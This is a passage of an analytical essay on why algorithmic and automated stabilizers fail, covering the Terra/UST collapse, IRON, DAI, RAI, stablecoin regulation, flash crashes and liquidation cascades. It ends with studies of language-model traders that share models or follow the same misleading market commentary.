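If the total market value of LUNA stays at $200, the program can cover a $100 redemption by creating 100 new LUNA, and the price of one LUNA falls from $2 to $1. If the total value is $120, the program must create 500, and the price falls from $1.20 to 20 cents. If the total value is $100 or less, no number is enough, because even nearly all the LUNA in existence would be worth less than $100.

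This calculation assumes that cancelling the UST adds nothing to the total value of LUNA. Liu and colleagues point out that fully rational investors would treat the outstanding UST as a claim on LUNA from the start, and so pay less for LUNA. Cancelling the UST would then raise LUNA's total value by the amount of the debt. With V at 120, it would rise to 220, the program would need to issue only 83 new LUNA, and the price would stay at $1.20.

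So dilution does not make a collapse inevitable, but avoiding one requires LUNA to have a solid value of its own. Liu and colleagues found that most of the demand for LUNA was speculative. Discussions on social media also suggested that many investors valued LUNA largely without regard to how much UST was outstanding.

The problem gets much worse if V falls during the redemptions. We start again with 100 LUNA worth $200 and 100 UST, so the backing is worth twice the debt. People redeem 20 UST at a time, and each round frightens LUNA's owners enough to cut its total value by $50.

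| Round | UST left before the round | Total value of LUNA | New LUNA needed | Price of one LUNA afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $200 | 11 | $1.80 |
| 2 | 80 | $150 | 17 | $1.17 |
| 3 | 60 | $100 | 32 | $0.62 |
| 4 | 40 | $50 | 107 | $0.19 |
| 5 | 20 | $0 | No number suffices | $0 |

Each redemption still removes UST from the market, as the designers intended, but it also weakens the backing of the remaining UST. Those who redeem in the first four rounds get their money and the last holders get nothing, so leaving early is rational even for someone who thinks the system is probably sound.

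Redemptions amplify a run when they worsen the ratio of backing to debt. This happens whenever each dollar redeemed reduces LUNA's total value by more dollars than that ratio. With backing at twice the debt, the threshold is $2, and in the example each redeemed dollar reduces LUNA's value by $2.50. If the reduction were only $1.50, the ratio would improve with every round and the run would die out. The threshold falls as UST grows relative to LUNA. Terra could therefore survive a shock when UST was small and collapse after a similar one later, under the same formula.

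### The yield that made UST popular

UST grew mainly because of Anchor, a savings and lending program on Terra's blockchain. Anchor paid depositors about 19.5 percent a year, while the main lending programs on Ethereum, a larger blockchain, paid about 2 or 3 percent on other stablecoins. Just before the crash, Anchor held around 12 billion of the 18.5 billion UST.

Anchor's borrowers paid far too little to cover this interest. Terraform and its affiliated reserve fund added $71 million to Anchor's reserve in July 2021 and $510 million in February 2022, both times by exchanging LUNA for new UST. By April the subsidy had reached $6 million a day. Borrowing was so cheap that at times up to 60 percent of the loans went straight back into Anchor as deposits.

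People made these choices, which the peg formula did not require. In November 2021, Terra's voters also approved two proposals from Kwon to convert nearly 89 million LUNA from a community fund into UST. This raised the supply of UST from 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion, so LUNA had to back correspondingly more UST.

Anchor was slow to correct its interest rate. Holders of its voting token earned more when deposits grew, while holders of LUNA bore the risk. In March 2022, Anchor's token holders voted to let the rate fall starting on 1 May, but by no more than 1.5 percentage points a month.

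### The run of May 2022

LUNA's price peaked at $119 on 5 April and then fell along with other cryptocurrencies. By 7 May, all LUNA was worth only about $4 billion more than all UST. Early that morning, a large wallet (an account on the blockchain) began to withdraw UST from Anchor and send it to the exchange Binance. Around noon, a second wallet withdrew 175 million UST and moved it to Ethereum, but did not yet sell it.

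That evening Terraform took 150 million UST out of Curve, a trading pool on Ethereum, as part of a planned move to a new pool. Four minutes later the first wallet withdrew its last 85 million UST from Anchor and sold them on Curve in a single trade, which pushed UST 0.8 percent below a dollar. The second wallet then sold 150 million, and the discount reached 2.5 percent. Terraform's trading bots bought enough UST to reduce the discount to half a percent. The two wallets had withdrawn about 400 million UST, or roughly 2 percent of the supply.

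On 8 May UST briefly fell to 98.5 cents. Depositors withdrew about a fifth of Anchor's deposits over those two days. The Luna Foundation Guard, a fund meant to defend the peg, announced that it would use $1.5 billion of its reserves. On 9 May LUNA's price fell by nearly half, and that evening its total value fell to that of the outstanding UST, the point where V equals 100 in the dilution example. Withdrawals accelerated and UST dropped to 75 cents.

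The fund sold bitcoin on 10 May to support the peg, according to *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem* (2024). By then dilution was driving the collapse. The Richmond Fed calculates that the supply of LUNA grew from 0.4 billion on 10 May to 32 billion on 12 May. By 13 May it was 5.89 trillion, and one LUNA was worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent. The validators, who run the computers that maintain the ledger, had halted the blockchain. They restarted it that day with the exchange between UST and LUNA switched off.

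Liu and colleagues had records of every transaction, so they could see who escaped the collapse. They calculated each wallet's losses between 6 and 13 May, excluding intermediaries and large institutions.

| Wallet's balance in Anchor before the run | Average loss |
|---|---|
| More than 10 million UST | 26% |
| 1 to 10 million UST | 32% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 UST | 60% |
| Less than 1,000 UST | 76% |

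The largest depositors had withdrawn almost everything by the end of 12 May. Owners of wallets with 1,000 to 10,000 UST started withdrawing almost two days after the largest depositors did, and still had about half their money in Anchor at the end of 12 May. Owners of the smallest wallets kept depositing until 10 May, apparently because they thought UST was cheap. Everybody could see the same ledger, but professional traders could interpret it faster. The public ledger probably also sped up the run, since large holders could see one another withdraw.

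Some investors blamed a deliberate attack, like speculative attacks on national currencies. Liu and colleagues think this unlikely, since the second wallet sold only after others had begun to. The Richmond Fed adds that borrowing UST to sell it would have been unprofitable because interest on such loans reached 500 percent. Uhlig fitted a theory of the crash to data at two-hour intervals and found that most holders waited until a suspension of redemptions looked rather likely. The run was fast by banking standards, but people had time to intervene and did so.

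### Redemptions that paid less than a dollar

Terra's code also failed to deliver the promised dollar's worth of LUNA for each UST redeemed. Cho (2023), in *A Token Economics Explanation for the De-Pegging of the Algorithmic Stablecoin*, calculated what people would have received by redeeming UST and selling the LUNA in each minute from 9 to 13 May. The code deducted a spread that grew with the volume of redemptions, averaging 20.7 percent during the run and peaking at 94.1 percent.

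At a spread of 20.7 percent, redeeming one UST brings in about 79 cents. No trader will pay more than that for it, so the profit motive that was supposed to hold the price at a dollar keeps it at 79 cents instead. In Cho's data, the market price closely followed the redemption value (correlation 0.955).

Without the spread, a trader could push down the price of LUNA on an exchange, redeem a large amount of UST for cheap LUNA, and profit when the price recovered. The designers therefore limited how much UST people could redeem each day at a low cost. From February 2022 the limit was $293 million, and at that pace redeeming all UST would have taken nine weeks.

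Cho regards this underpayment as a key cause of the collapse. It surely made matters worse in the first days, but paying redeemers in full would have required even more new LUNA. Once LUNA's total value fell below that of the outstanding UST, no redemption limit could have ensured that every UST holder was repaid in full. Terra raised the limit during the run, and the Richmond Fed thinks this only encouraged more holders to rush out.

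### Iron Finance's late price

A smaller coin, Iron Finance's IRON, had already failed in much the same way, losing its peg on 16 June 2021. Each IRON had about 75 cents of backing in USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer holds dollar reserves. The other 25 cents came from TITAN, a token Iron Finance created itself.

*Runs on Algorithmic Stablecoins* (Adams and Ibert, 2022) traces Iron Finance's failure to a delay in measuring the price of TITAN. The program used TITAN's average price over the previous ten minutes. If that average is $40 but TITAN has already fallen to $20, a user creating one IRON must supply 75 cents of USDC and 25 cents' worth of TITAN at the old price. That is 0.00625 TITAN, which now costs only 12.5 cents. The user gets an IRON for 87.5 cents and can sell it for up to a dollar, which pushes IRON's price down. Anyone redeeming an IRON also receives assets worth only 87.5 cents.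 The delay therefore lowered the program's effective target below a dollar while TITAN was crashing.

The designers had included a second stabilizer. Whenever IRON traded below a dollar, the program raised the required share of USDC by a quarter of a percentage point per hour. Getting from 75 to 100 percent would have taken 100 hours, but TITAN fell from $60 to almost nothing within a few hours. Iron Finance bought TITAN with its spare reserves, which raised the price only temporarily.

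Using the current price instead of a ten-minute average would have made manipulation easier, as Adams and Ibert acknowledge. A controller has to choose between late data and data that are easier to falsify. Full outside backing would have made that choice much less important.

Iron Finance ran the same code on another blockchain with a different companion token, and that version kept its peg throughout the run, so the code did not make a collapse that day inevitable. TITAN had risen by more than 600 percent in the week before, and then large holders suddenly sold. The other token fell less sharply. A comparison of only two coins is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that such designs survive small shocks and fail in large ones.

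In 2021, before Terra collapsed, Clements argued in *Built to Fail* that algorithmic stablecoins depend on a minimum level of demand, on traders who have no duty to step in, and on reliable prices, and that a crisis threatens all three. The survey *SoK* (2025) notes that academics had also discussed Terra's weakness in particular before the collapse.

### DAI on 12 March 2020

DAI, by comparison, was backed by assets from outside its own system, mostly ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Ether would have kept its value if DAI had failed. To borrow 100 newly created DAI, users of a program called Maker had to lock up cryptocurrency worth at least $150. If a borrower's ether lost too much value, the program auctioned it for DAI to cover the debt.

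On 12 and 13 March 2020, as the pandemic frightened investors everywhere, ether lost about half its value. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that the program then started 4,447 auctions of collateral from about 1,200 borrowers. Only about four operators were running bots to bid in them, and the Ethereum network was so congested that many bids did not get through. One bot broke down for several hours, another ran out of DAI, and two began to bid practically nothing and won because they had no competition.

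*(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (Klages-Mundt and Minca, 2019), whose later version covers the crash, estimates that the winners took about $8 million of ether for almost nothing. Maker was left with a shortfall of about 5.4 million DAI.

Unlike UST's price, DAI's rose, reaching $1.126, because borrowers needed DAI to repay their debts and could hardly find any. If a borrower owed 100 DAI and their ether had dropped from $150 to $112.50, repaying the debt at a dollar per DAI would leave $12.50. At $1.126, repayment would cost $112.60, slightly more than all the ether was worth. Each borrower forced to buy DAI raises the cost for the next. Klages-Mundt and Minca predicted such a spiral in the first version of their paper, nine months before the crash. *While Stability Lasts* (2020) observes that DAI traded at a high premium on the day of the crash even though it had become much riskier.

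Owners of a token called MKR vote on Maker's decisions. They changed the auction settings, added USDC as a form of collateral and let the program sell new MKR to cover the shortfall. MakerDAO praised its members for acting quickly, and they did for a group that decides by vote, but the auctions had ended before any vote could help. According to Crowdfund Insider, Maker later gave its governance the power to suspend auctions immediately.

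Maker refilled its reserves by selling 20,980 new MKR for 5.3 million DAI. The same kind of dilution destroyed Terra, but Maker's new tokens amounted to only about 2 percent of those in existence. Issuing new shares is a good way to cover a small loss when the company has value apart from the debt, but new shares cannot be the main backing for the whole currency.

The borrowers who had lost their ether fared worse. That September, Maker's voters rejected compensating them, with 65 percent of the votes cast against it. Only 38 MKR holders voted, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020).

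The decision to add USDC also had an unexpected drawback. In March 2023 USDC lost its peg when $3.3 billion of its reserves got stuck at the failed Silicon Valley Bank. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) found that programs offering to exchange USDC for other stablecoins passed the stress on to DAI. The repair people made after one crisis thus helped spread another, although without it DAI might have had other problems in the meantime.

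### RAI's automatic controller

RAI is the best example of a stablecoin that combined outside backing with an automatic controller. The company Reflexer launched it in February 2021. Users created RAI by locking up ether worth considerably more than the RAI they borrowed, much as with DAI. The program tried to bring RAI's market price towards a "redemption price", which started at $3.14 and could drift up or down rather than being fixed at a dollar.

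The instrument was the redemption rate, the speed at which the redemption price rises or falls. In simplified form,

redemption rate = a × gap + b × sum of past gaps,

where the gap is the redemption price minus the market price, and a and b are positive constants. Engineers call this a proportional-integral controller, and ordinary ones regulate temperature and speed in countless machines.

Suppose the redemption price is $3.00 and RAI trades at $3.06. The program starts to lower the redemption price. Because the program values debts at this price, borrowing becomes more attractive, and people create new RAI and sell it. Holders also expect the price to fall, so they have a reason to sell. If RAI trades at $2.94 instead, the redemption price rises, which encourages borrowers to buy RAI and repay their debts while it is cheap to do so.

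Reflexer planned to remove human control over RAI step by step, so RAI was heading for the level on the scale of authority at which nobody can change the controller. Yet RAI did not collapse, even when ether lost more than three quarters of its value between late 2021 and mid-2022. Shortly after Terra's failure, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a good test for such coins, namely whether the system could shrink to zero users without anyone being cheated. RAI passed in principle because every coin was backed by ether worth more than the coin itself, whereas UST failed because it relied on LUNA, which would be worth nothing without users.

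RAI's success has clear limits. It stayed small, so it never faced a run close to the size of Terra's. Its task was also easier, because its target could move and it did not have to defend a fixed price. During long stretches of negative redemption rates, RAI holders slowly lost money in dollar terms. And the controller could not have protected RAI if ether had fallen faster than the program could sell it, as almost happened to DAI. Still, an autonomous controller with proper backing survived two severe downturns, which is evidence against the view that autonomy alone dooms such coins.

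### Whether autonomy was to blame

Human discretion mattered too much in Terra for autonomy to explain its failure. When UST lost its peg in May 2021, falling below 92 cents, people rescued it in secret. Kwon claimed that the algorithm had restored the peg, but the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says the price recovered only after a trading firm agreed to buy millions of dollars' worth of UST. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

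Terra's algorithm failed its first serious test, and an undisclosed human override concealed the failure. Investors then put in much more money, and by May 2022 the market for UST was about nine times as large. Liu and colleagues found that, other things equal, wallets that had been on Terra longer lost more in the final run. They suggest that some of the owners had seen the peg recover in 2021 and trusted it to do so again.

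People intervened on a larger scale in 2022. The Luna Foundation Guard spent $2.8 billion, almost all of it in bitcoin, and Terraform spent another $613 million, according to an audit described in The Block's *Luna Foundation Guard says it spent $2.8 billion to defend UST peg* (2022). On 16 May the fund had only 313 of its roughly 80,000 bitcoin left (Locke, Fortune, 2022). US prosecutors say Kwon controlled this supposedly independent fund and misappropriated hundreds of millions of dollars from it.

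In *A market that fell under the spell of the moon*, Coppola and Kaminska argue that the reserve itself was probably a fatal mistake. They say that buying bitcoin signaled to the market that Terraform no longer trusted its own mechanism, and gave large traders something valuable to seize by breaking the peg. The claim about lost trust is plausible. But they show no trades that anyone made in order to seize the reserve, and UST had nearly collapsed in 2021, before the fund existed. A simpler explanation is that the reserve's $2.8 billion covered about 15 percent of the debt and traders knew it. The Richmond Fed notes that Hong Kong's reserves were more than three times its outstanding currency when it fought off speculators during the Asian financial crisis.

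The power to halt Terra was also insecure, because it depended on the value of LUNA, as the peg did. Owners of LUNA chose the validators and voted on changes, with one vote per token. As the price collapsed, anybody could buy control of the network for almost nothing. According to the Richmond Fed, Terra halted its blockchain to reduce this risk. The halt also stopped redemptions, but it came only after LUNA had lost nearly all its value.

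Autonomy probably made the collapse faster and its losses more unequal, which is a serious fault, but it did not cause the shortfall. A human bank manager would probably have closed the doors on 9 May, long before printing trillions of shares. The program kept creating LUNA because nobody had given it a condition for stopping. An earlier pause would have spared LUNA owners much of the dilution and might have let UST holders share what was left more equally, but it would not have created the missing value.

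The designs become easier to compare when the backing, the code and the source of emergency money are separate.

| | Backing | Main fault in the code | Emergency money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UST, 2022 | LUNA, plus a reserve of about 15% | Redemptions paid less than promised | The reserve, which ran out | Below $0.20 |
| IRON, 2021 | 75% USDC, the rest TITAN | Late prices, slow correction | A small reserve, which ran out | About $0.75 |
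| DAI, 2020 | Over 100%, mostly ether | Auctions that a single bidder could win | Sale of new MKR | Rose to $1.13, then recovered |
| RAI, 2021–22 | Over 100%, ether | No fatal one | None | No collapse |

After the panic, IRON was worth almost exactly as much as the outside collateral backing it. DAI's code failed badly, perhaps worse than IRON's, but its holders were protected because there was enough collateral to absorb the losses. Better code could have saved the borrowers' ether in the DAI auctions and might also have slowed the run on IRON.

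Some designers still hope that better code can make stablecoins more reliable. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026), motivated by DAI's crash, proposes a system of software agents that would detect manipulated signals and give them less weight. This could help with a false price or a rigged auction, but it would have done little for Terra because the most alarming signals there were true.

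A lender of last resort, normally a central bank, lends to a sound bank that cannot sell its assets quickly enough to pay depositors. The Richmond Fed stresses that stablecoins have neither this support nor deposit insurance. Such a lender could have helped DAI in March 2020, since a temporary supply of DAI would have let more people bid for ether that was still sound. Terra's case was different because a lender would have had to accept LUNA as security, and a loan against LUNA on 9 May would not have been repaid. Terraform acted as a kind of lender of last resort in 2021, when UST was small, which led to a larger collapse a year later.

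Even a well-backed coin under human management may need public help. USDC recovered in March 2023 after the US government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank. National currencies can rely on a government's power to tax when other resources run out, as Coppola and Kaminska point out, but stablecoin issuers have no equivalent.

Pegs under human control also break when the backing is inadequate. Governments have often abandoned currency pegs after spending their reserves. In November 2025, a few weeks after a wave of forced selling in crypto markets, the company Stream Finance disclosed that an outside fund manager had lost about $93 million of its assets. Its dollar token, xUSD, lost roughly three quarters of its value almost at once. Its collapse also brought down deUSD, whose issuer had lent heavily to Stream. Both tokens were backed by investments that people had chosen poorly.

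People caused another failure in 2025 by changing the code. The platform Synthetix had issued a dollar token, sUSD, backed by its own token, SNX. Users had an incentive to buy sUSD when it was cheap, because they needed it to repay their individual debts. Synthetix then moved those debts into a common pool, which largely removed the incentive, and in April sUSD fell below 70 cents. The people who govern a platform can therefore remove a stabilizing mechanism as well as repair one. Something similar happened at the lending platform Compound, where voters approved an upgrade containing an error that gave away tokens. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) uses the Compound case to show how hard it is to reverse a decision once the code has executed it.

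### How the law treats such coins

Since Terra's collapse, the United States and the European Union have both passed stablecoin laws that focus on how the coins are backed. Neither has a general rule on how much of a coin's operation may be automatic.

The US GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires the issuer of a payment stablecoin to hold at least a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury debt or similarly safe assets for each dollar of coins. Its rules take effect by January 2027. A token like LUNA would not qualify as a reserve, but Congress did not ban endogenous collateral outright. An earlier House bill would have imposed a two-year moratorium on new coins of this kind, while the final act only instructed the Treasury to study them. A coin that no issuer is obliged to redeem may fall outside the act's definition of a payment stablecoin.

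The stablecoin rules in the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which have applied since June 2024, are more direct. A token that aims to match the value of a single official currency counts as an e-money token, whatever mechanism is supposed to keep its price stable, and the regulation's preamble explicitly includes algorithmic stablecoins. Only a bank or a licensed e-money institution may issue one to the public, and holders can redeem it for money at face value at any time. UST would have failed the redemption requirement from launch, because its holders could redeem it only for LUNA. A coin like RAI, which is not tied to a fixed amount of any currency, would probably come under MiCA's lighter rules for other crypto-assets.

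Both laws also forbid issuers to pay interest on these coins, which only partly addresses the incentive that made UST so large. The American ban, as Congress passed it in 2025, applies to issuers, so it might not cover a program like Anchor, which was formally separate from the one that issued UST. The European ban also covers companies that provide crypto services, so a company offering Anchor's 19.5 percent to European customers would find the ban much harder to avoid.

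## Flash crashes and automated agents that act alike

UST collapsed because its backing was worth almost nothing without UST. A market can also crash when its assets are sound and every program does what its owner intended. This usually happens because each program reacts to something that the other programs' trades change, such as the price or trading volume. A central bank that automated its policy would add another program to markets that already contain many, so it matters how they behave together.

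### Portfolio insurance in 1987

In the 1980s many pension funds wanted to own shares but limit their losses. Portfolio insurance was meant to do this with a simple rule: sell shares as prices fall and buy them back as prices rise. Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $80 million. Under one version of the rule, it holds shares worth three times the $20 million difference, so it starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10 percent, the fund loses $6 million and the difference shrinks to $14 million. The fund can now hold only $42 million in shares but still has $54 million, so it sells $12 million worth.

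This protects a single fund well, provided that somebody will buy its shares at close to the current price. When many funds follow the rule, their sales push the price down and trigger further sales. For small movements, the fund in the example sells about 2 percent of its shares each time prices fall by 1 percent. Suppose such funds own a fraction h of all shares, and a hurried sale of 1 percent of all shares lowers prices by 5 percent. Every 1 percent fall then causes a further fall of g percent, where

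g = 2 × h × 5 = 10h.

The further fall triggers more sales. If g is below 1, each fall is smaller than the one before, and they add up to the initial fall divided by 1 − g.

| Shares owned by insured funds | g | Total fall after bad news worth 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 6% |
| 8% | 0.8 | 15% |
| 10% or more | 1 or more | Continues until new buyers arrive or the funds run out of shares |

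A manager who tested the rule on past prices would have found nothing wrong with it, because hardly anybody had followed it in the past.

On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Rajan asks whether correlated behaviour is the greatest danger from AI in finance, and gives portfolio insurance as the example. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash portfolio insurance caused, since prices also fell steeply in countries where few funds used it. It probably did more harm because other investors could not tell its mechanical sales from sales by people who knew something bad, and so hesitated to buy.

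### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 flash crash unfolded in minutes, and its worst phase in seconds. It began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces much of the official timeline from the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the trade publication FOW, gives more figures from the regulators' report.

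| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by 3 percent |
| About 2:45 | In some 15 seconds, high-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of the level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading |
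| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:51 | The sell program stops |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The fund company was selling as an ordinary precaution against losses on shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Using volume as a guide seems sensible because a busy market can usually absorb a larger order. In May 2010, the program sold the first 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. Selling that many had taken more than five hours in an earlier sale, when the company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time.

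Trading volume was a misleading guide for the program because high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. For example, at a volume of 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 900. If fast traders resell those contracts to one another until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700 in the next minute, even though no more long-term investors have bought any. The program actually sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, an average of about 2,700 a minute.

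The arithmetic resembles that of portfolio insurance, with volume in place of price. Let B be the volume that has nothing to do with the program, and suppose each contract the program sells changes hands n times before it reaches a long-term buyer. The program's sales per minute, s, then settle where

s = 0.09 × (B + n·s), or s = 0.09B/(1 − 0.09n).

When B is 10,000, sales settle at about 990 a minute if n is 1, at 1,960 if n is 6 and at 9,000 if n is 10. If n is 12 or more, they grow every minute until the order is complete. In the 15 seconds before the pause, fast traders accounted for 49 percent of the volume, so the total was about 55,000 contracts. That volume alone required nearly 5,000 more sales.

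Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the account on each side. They found that fast traders had not panicked, since the relationship between their holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before it. Slower market makers did change their behaviour. But the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, and the program had 75,000 to sell. They could hold contracts briefly until a buyer arrived, but not replace the buyers who stayed away.

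This result is a problem for anyone who wants to certify trading programs one at a time. The fast traders' programs would have passed a test based on their behaviour on 3 May, and they behaved the same way on 6 May. The danger came from combining them with a seller that treated their trades as a sign of demand. The programs didn't need to be alike to cause harm, since the seller and the fast traders followed quite different strategies.

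The seller, Waddell & Reed, rejected the blame in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. It said its 75,000 contracts were about 1 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily. But the whole day is a poor comparison, because the program sold 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, over two fifths of the roughly 80,000 that long-term sellers sold net in those minutes. Long-term buyers took only about 50,000.

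But a better argument for the company is that its program sold the remaining 40,000 contracts after the pause, in about six minutes, more than twice the earlier pace, and the price still rose. Long-term sellers sold over 110,000 contracts during the recovery, more than during the fall, but this time long-term buyers matched them. Heavy selling was therefore not enough to cause a crash. It also required a shortage of buyers, who had been nervous about prices and volatility since before 2:32.

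Other explanations of the crash focus on different factors. The data company Nanex argued that the seller's orders traded only when buyers accepted their price, but Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half were market orders, which trade immediately. They also suggested that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and a large share fund had broken down. David Easley and colleagues found signs of abnormal order flow hours earlier. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged the trader Navinder Sarao with fraud and manipulation, including using programs to place deceptive orders, according to Encyclopedia.pub. These accounts can all be partly true, because it takes less selling pressure to make prices fall when a market is already thin.

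The E-mini stopped falling after the five-second pause, perhaps because of it, but a second and larger crisis followed in individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices. Many came from ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, which, like a small version of portfolio insurance, sell automatically once a price falls far enough.

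### Bonds in 2014 and crypto in 2025

On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds shot up and fell back within minutes, with no news that easily explained it. Brunnermeier treats this "flash rally" and the 2010 crash as early warnings about AI traders. Such episodes can run in either direction and can occur even in one of the world's most heavily traded markets. Brunnermeier argues that people will bet against a sudden price move only if they understand it. If they cannot tell why AI traders are buying, they will stand aside, and the price will move further. This is a prediction about future markets, but the lack of buyers in the crashes of 1987 and 2010 makes it plausible.

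The forced selling in crypto markets on 10 October 2025 bears more directly on stabilization, because exchanges' own safety controls did much of the selling. Crypto traders rely heavily on perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. A trader might deposit $10 to hold a $100 position in bitcoin. A 10 percent fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange's software automatically sells the position shortly before that point. The sale protects the exchange and the other party to the contract, but it also lowers the price a little, which brings the next trader closer to a forced sale.

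News about US tariffs triggered the cascade, and *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates its onset to 20:50 UTC. Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover forced sales that bring in less than the trader owes. That evening the losses exhausted these funds, and several exchanges turned at the same time to their last resort, autodeleveraging, in which an exchange closes the positions of winning traders because it can no longer count on the losers to pay them. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) calls it the largest episode of its kind. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) found that the exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2 billion of positions this way that day, with a concentrated burst between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC.

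Exchanges decided by hand how to spread such losses among customers until Huobi automated the process in 2015. The automatic version balances an exchange's books within seconds, but it can trigger selling on other exchanges. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of bitcoin and has bet the same amount on a fall, so that price changes barely affect it. If the price drops and the exchange closes the winning bet, the fund stands to lose from any further fall, and the obvious response is to sell its bitcoin on another exchange.

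*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* describes the forced selling as "subcritical branching", meaning that each forced sale led to fewer than one further forced sale on average. In the terms used for portfolio insurance, g was below 1. The exchanges' controls magnified the tariff shock but could not have kept the fall going by themselves. The estimate covers only October 2025, because the detailed trade records begin in May of that year.

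Such cascades look difficult to predict. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compared seven of them and found that the early-warning signals differed from one event to the next. A controller trained to recognize one crash might therefore miss another. The paper also had to infer forced sales from other data because Binance no longer publishes detailed records of them.

Traders may also have reacted to the controls. *Autodeleveraging* reports that the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was still down by nearly half some weeks later, while Binance's had recovered. Traders may have left because they had learned that Hyperliquid would close their winning positions in a crisis, though other differences between the exchanges could also explain the gap.

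Of the programs in these episodes, only the 2010 trading pause was a loop for stabilizing a market. Portfolio insurance and forced liquidation are also stabilization loops, but they stabilize one fund's wealth or one trader's collateral, and they do so by selling in a market that everybody shares. Waddell & Reed's program had no stabilizing purpose, and nobody has traced the 2014 rally to a stabilization loop. The episodes are therefore poor evidence about how software would set an interest rate, but much better evidence that a controller can succeed at its own task while making other controllers' tasks harder.

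### One model behind many traders

Modern AI could make traders alike in a new way, because many firms rent the same few language models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) works out the consequences mathematically. Suppose 100 funds each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly dumping their shares on a given day. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more funds do so together is less than one in ten million. If the error comes from a flaw in a model they all use, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 sell at once. Both cases average one mistake a day, so a regulator who checked funds individually would see no difference.

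Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their conclusion is strongest for irreversible harm, but in that case it follows from their assumption that no reviewer can stop the harmful action in time. Their numbers are illustrative and do not establish how large the risk is in practice.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tried to measure it. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's order that the gap between price and fair value could explain. They then compared what was left over. If the leftovers have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N models is

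(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so averaging over ten models reduces the variance only to about 0.011, and averaging over a thousand would hardly reduce it further. If the models were independent, averaging over ten would reduce it to 0.002.

More capable models had more similar leftovers, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. If this is right, using several suppliers would be a weak safeguard. But the result is based on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so a single unusual one could produce the pattern, and the usual significance tests overstate the evidence. Most of the models were also small and far less capable than the best available in late 2026.

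### When traders believe the same false story

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for one share. The share's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and drops to 90 after two thirds. The models see a noisy estimate of this value and trade alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. The price rises when there are more buyers than sellers.

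The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of traders that were language models rose. When every trader was a language model, the remaining error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, did worst because it placed the most cautious orders. Acting alike helped here because the models' shared view was correct.

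In another experiment, every model also received the same eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed and vague, the models still kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders alone did. But when all eight pieces said the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the models to use a lower figure, the pricing error in a market of only language models rose to between five and seven times that of a market of noise traders.

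When a share's true value jumps to 120 and its price is still 100, a trader should buy. But a trader who believes that 120 overstates the true value by 25 to 30 percent thinks the share is worth 92 to 96, and sells. Only 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, which is worse than chance, compared with 54 percent for Haiku and 68 percent for Gemini.

Sharing a source of information did harm only when the source was wrong, unanimous and persistent. The commentary was also close to an instruction, and the simulation had no traders who could profit by ignoring it. In a real market some would try, although they might run out of money before the price moved back in their favor.

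### Bank runs among language models

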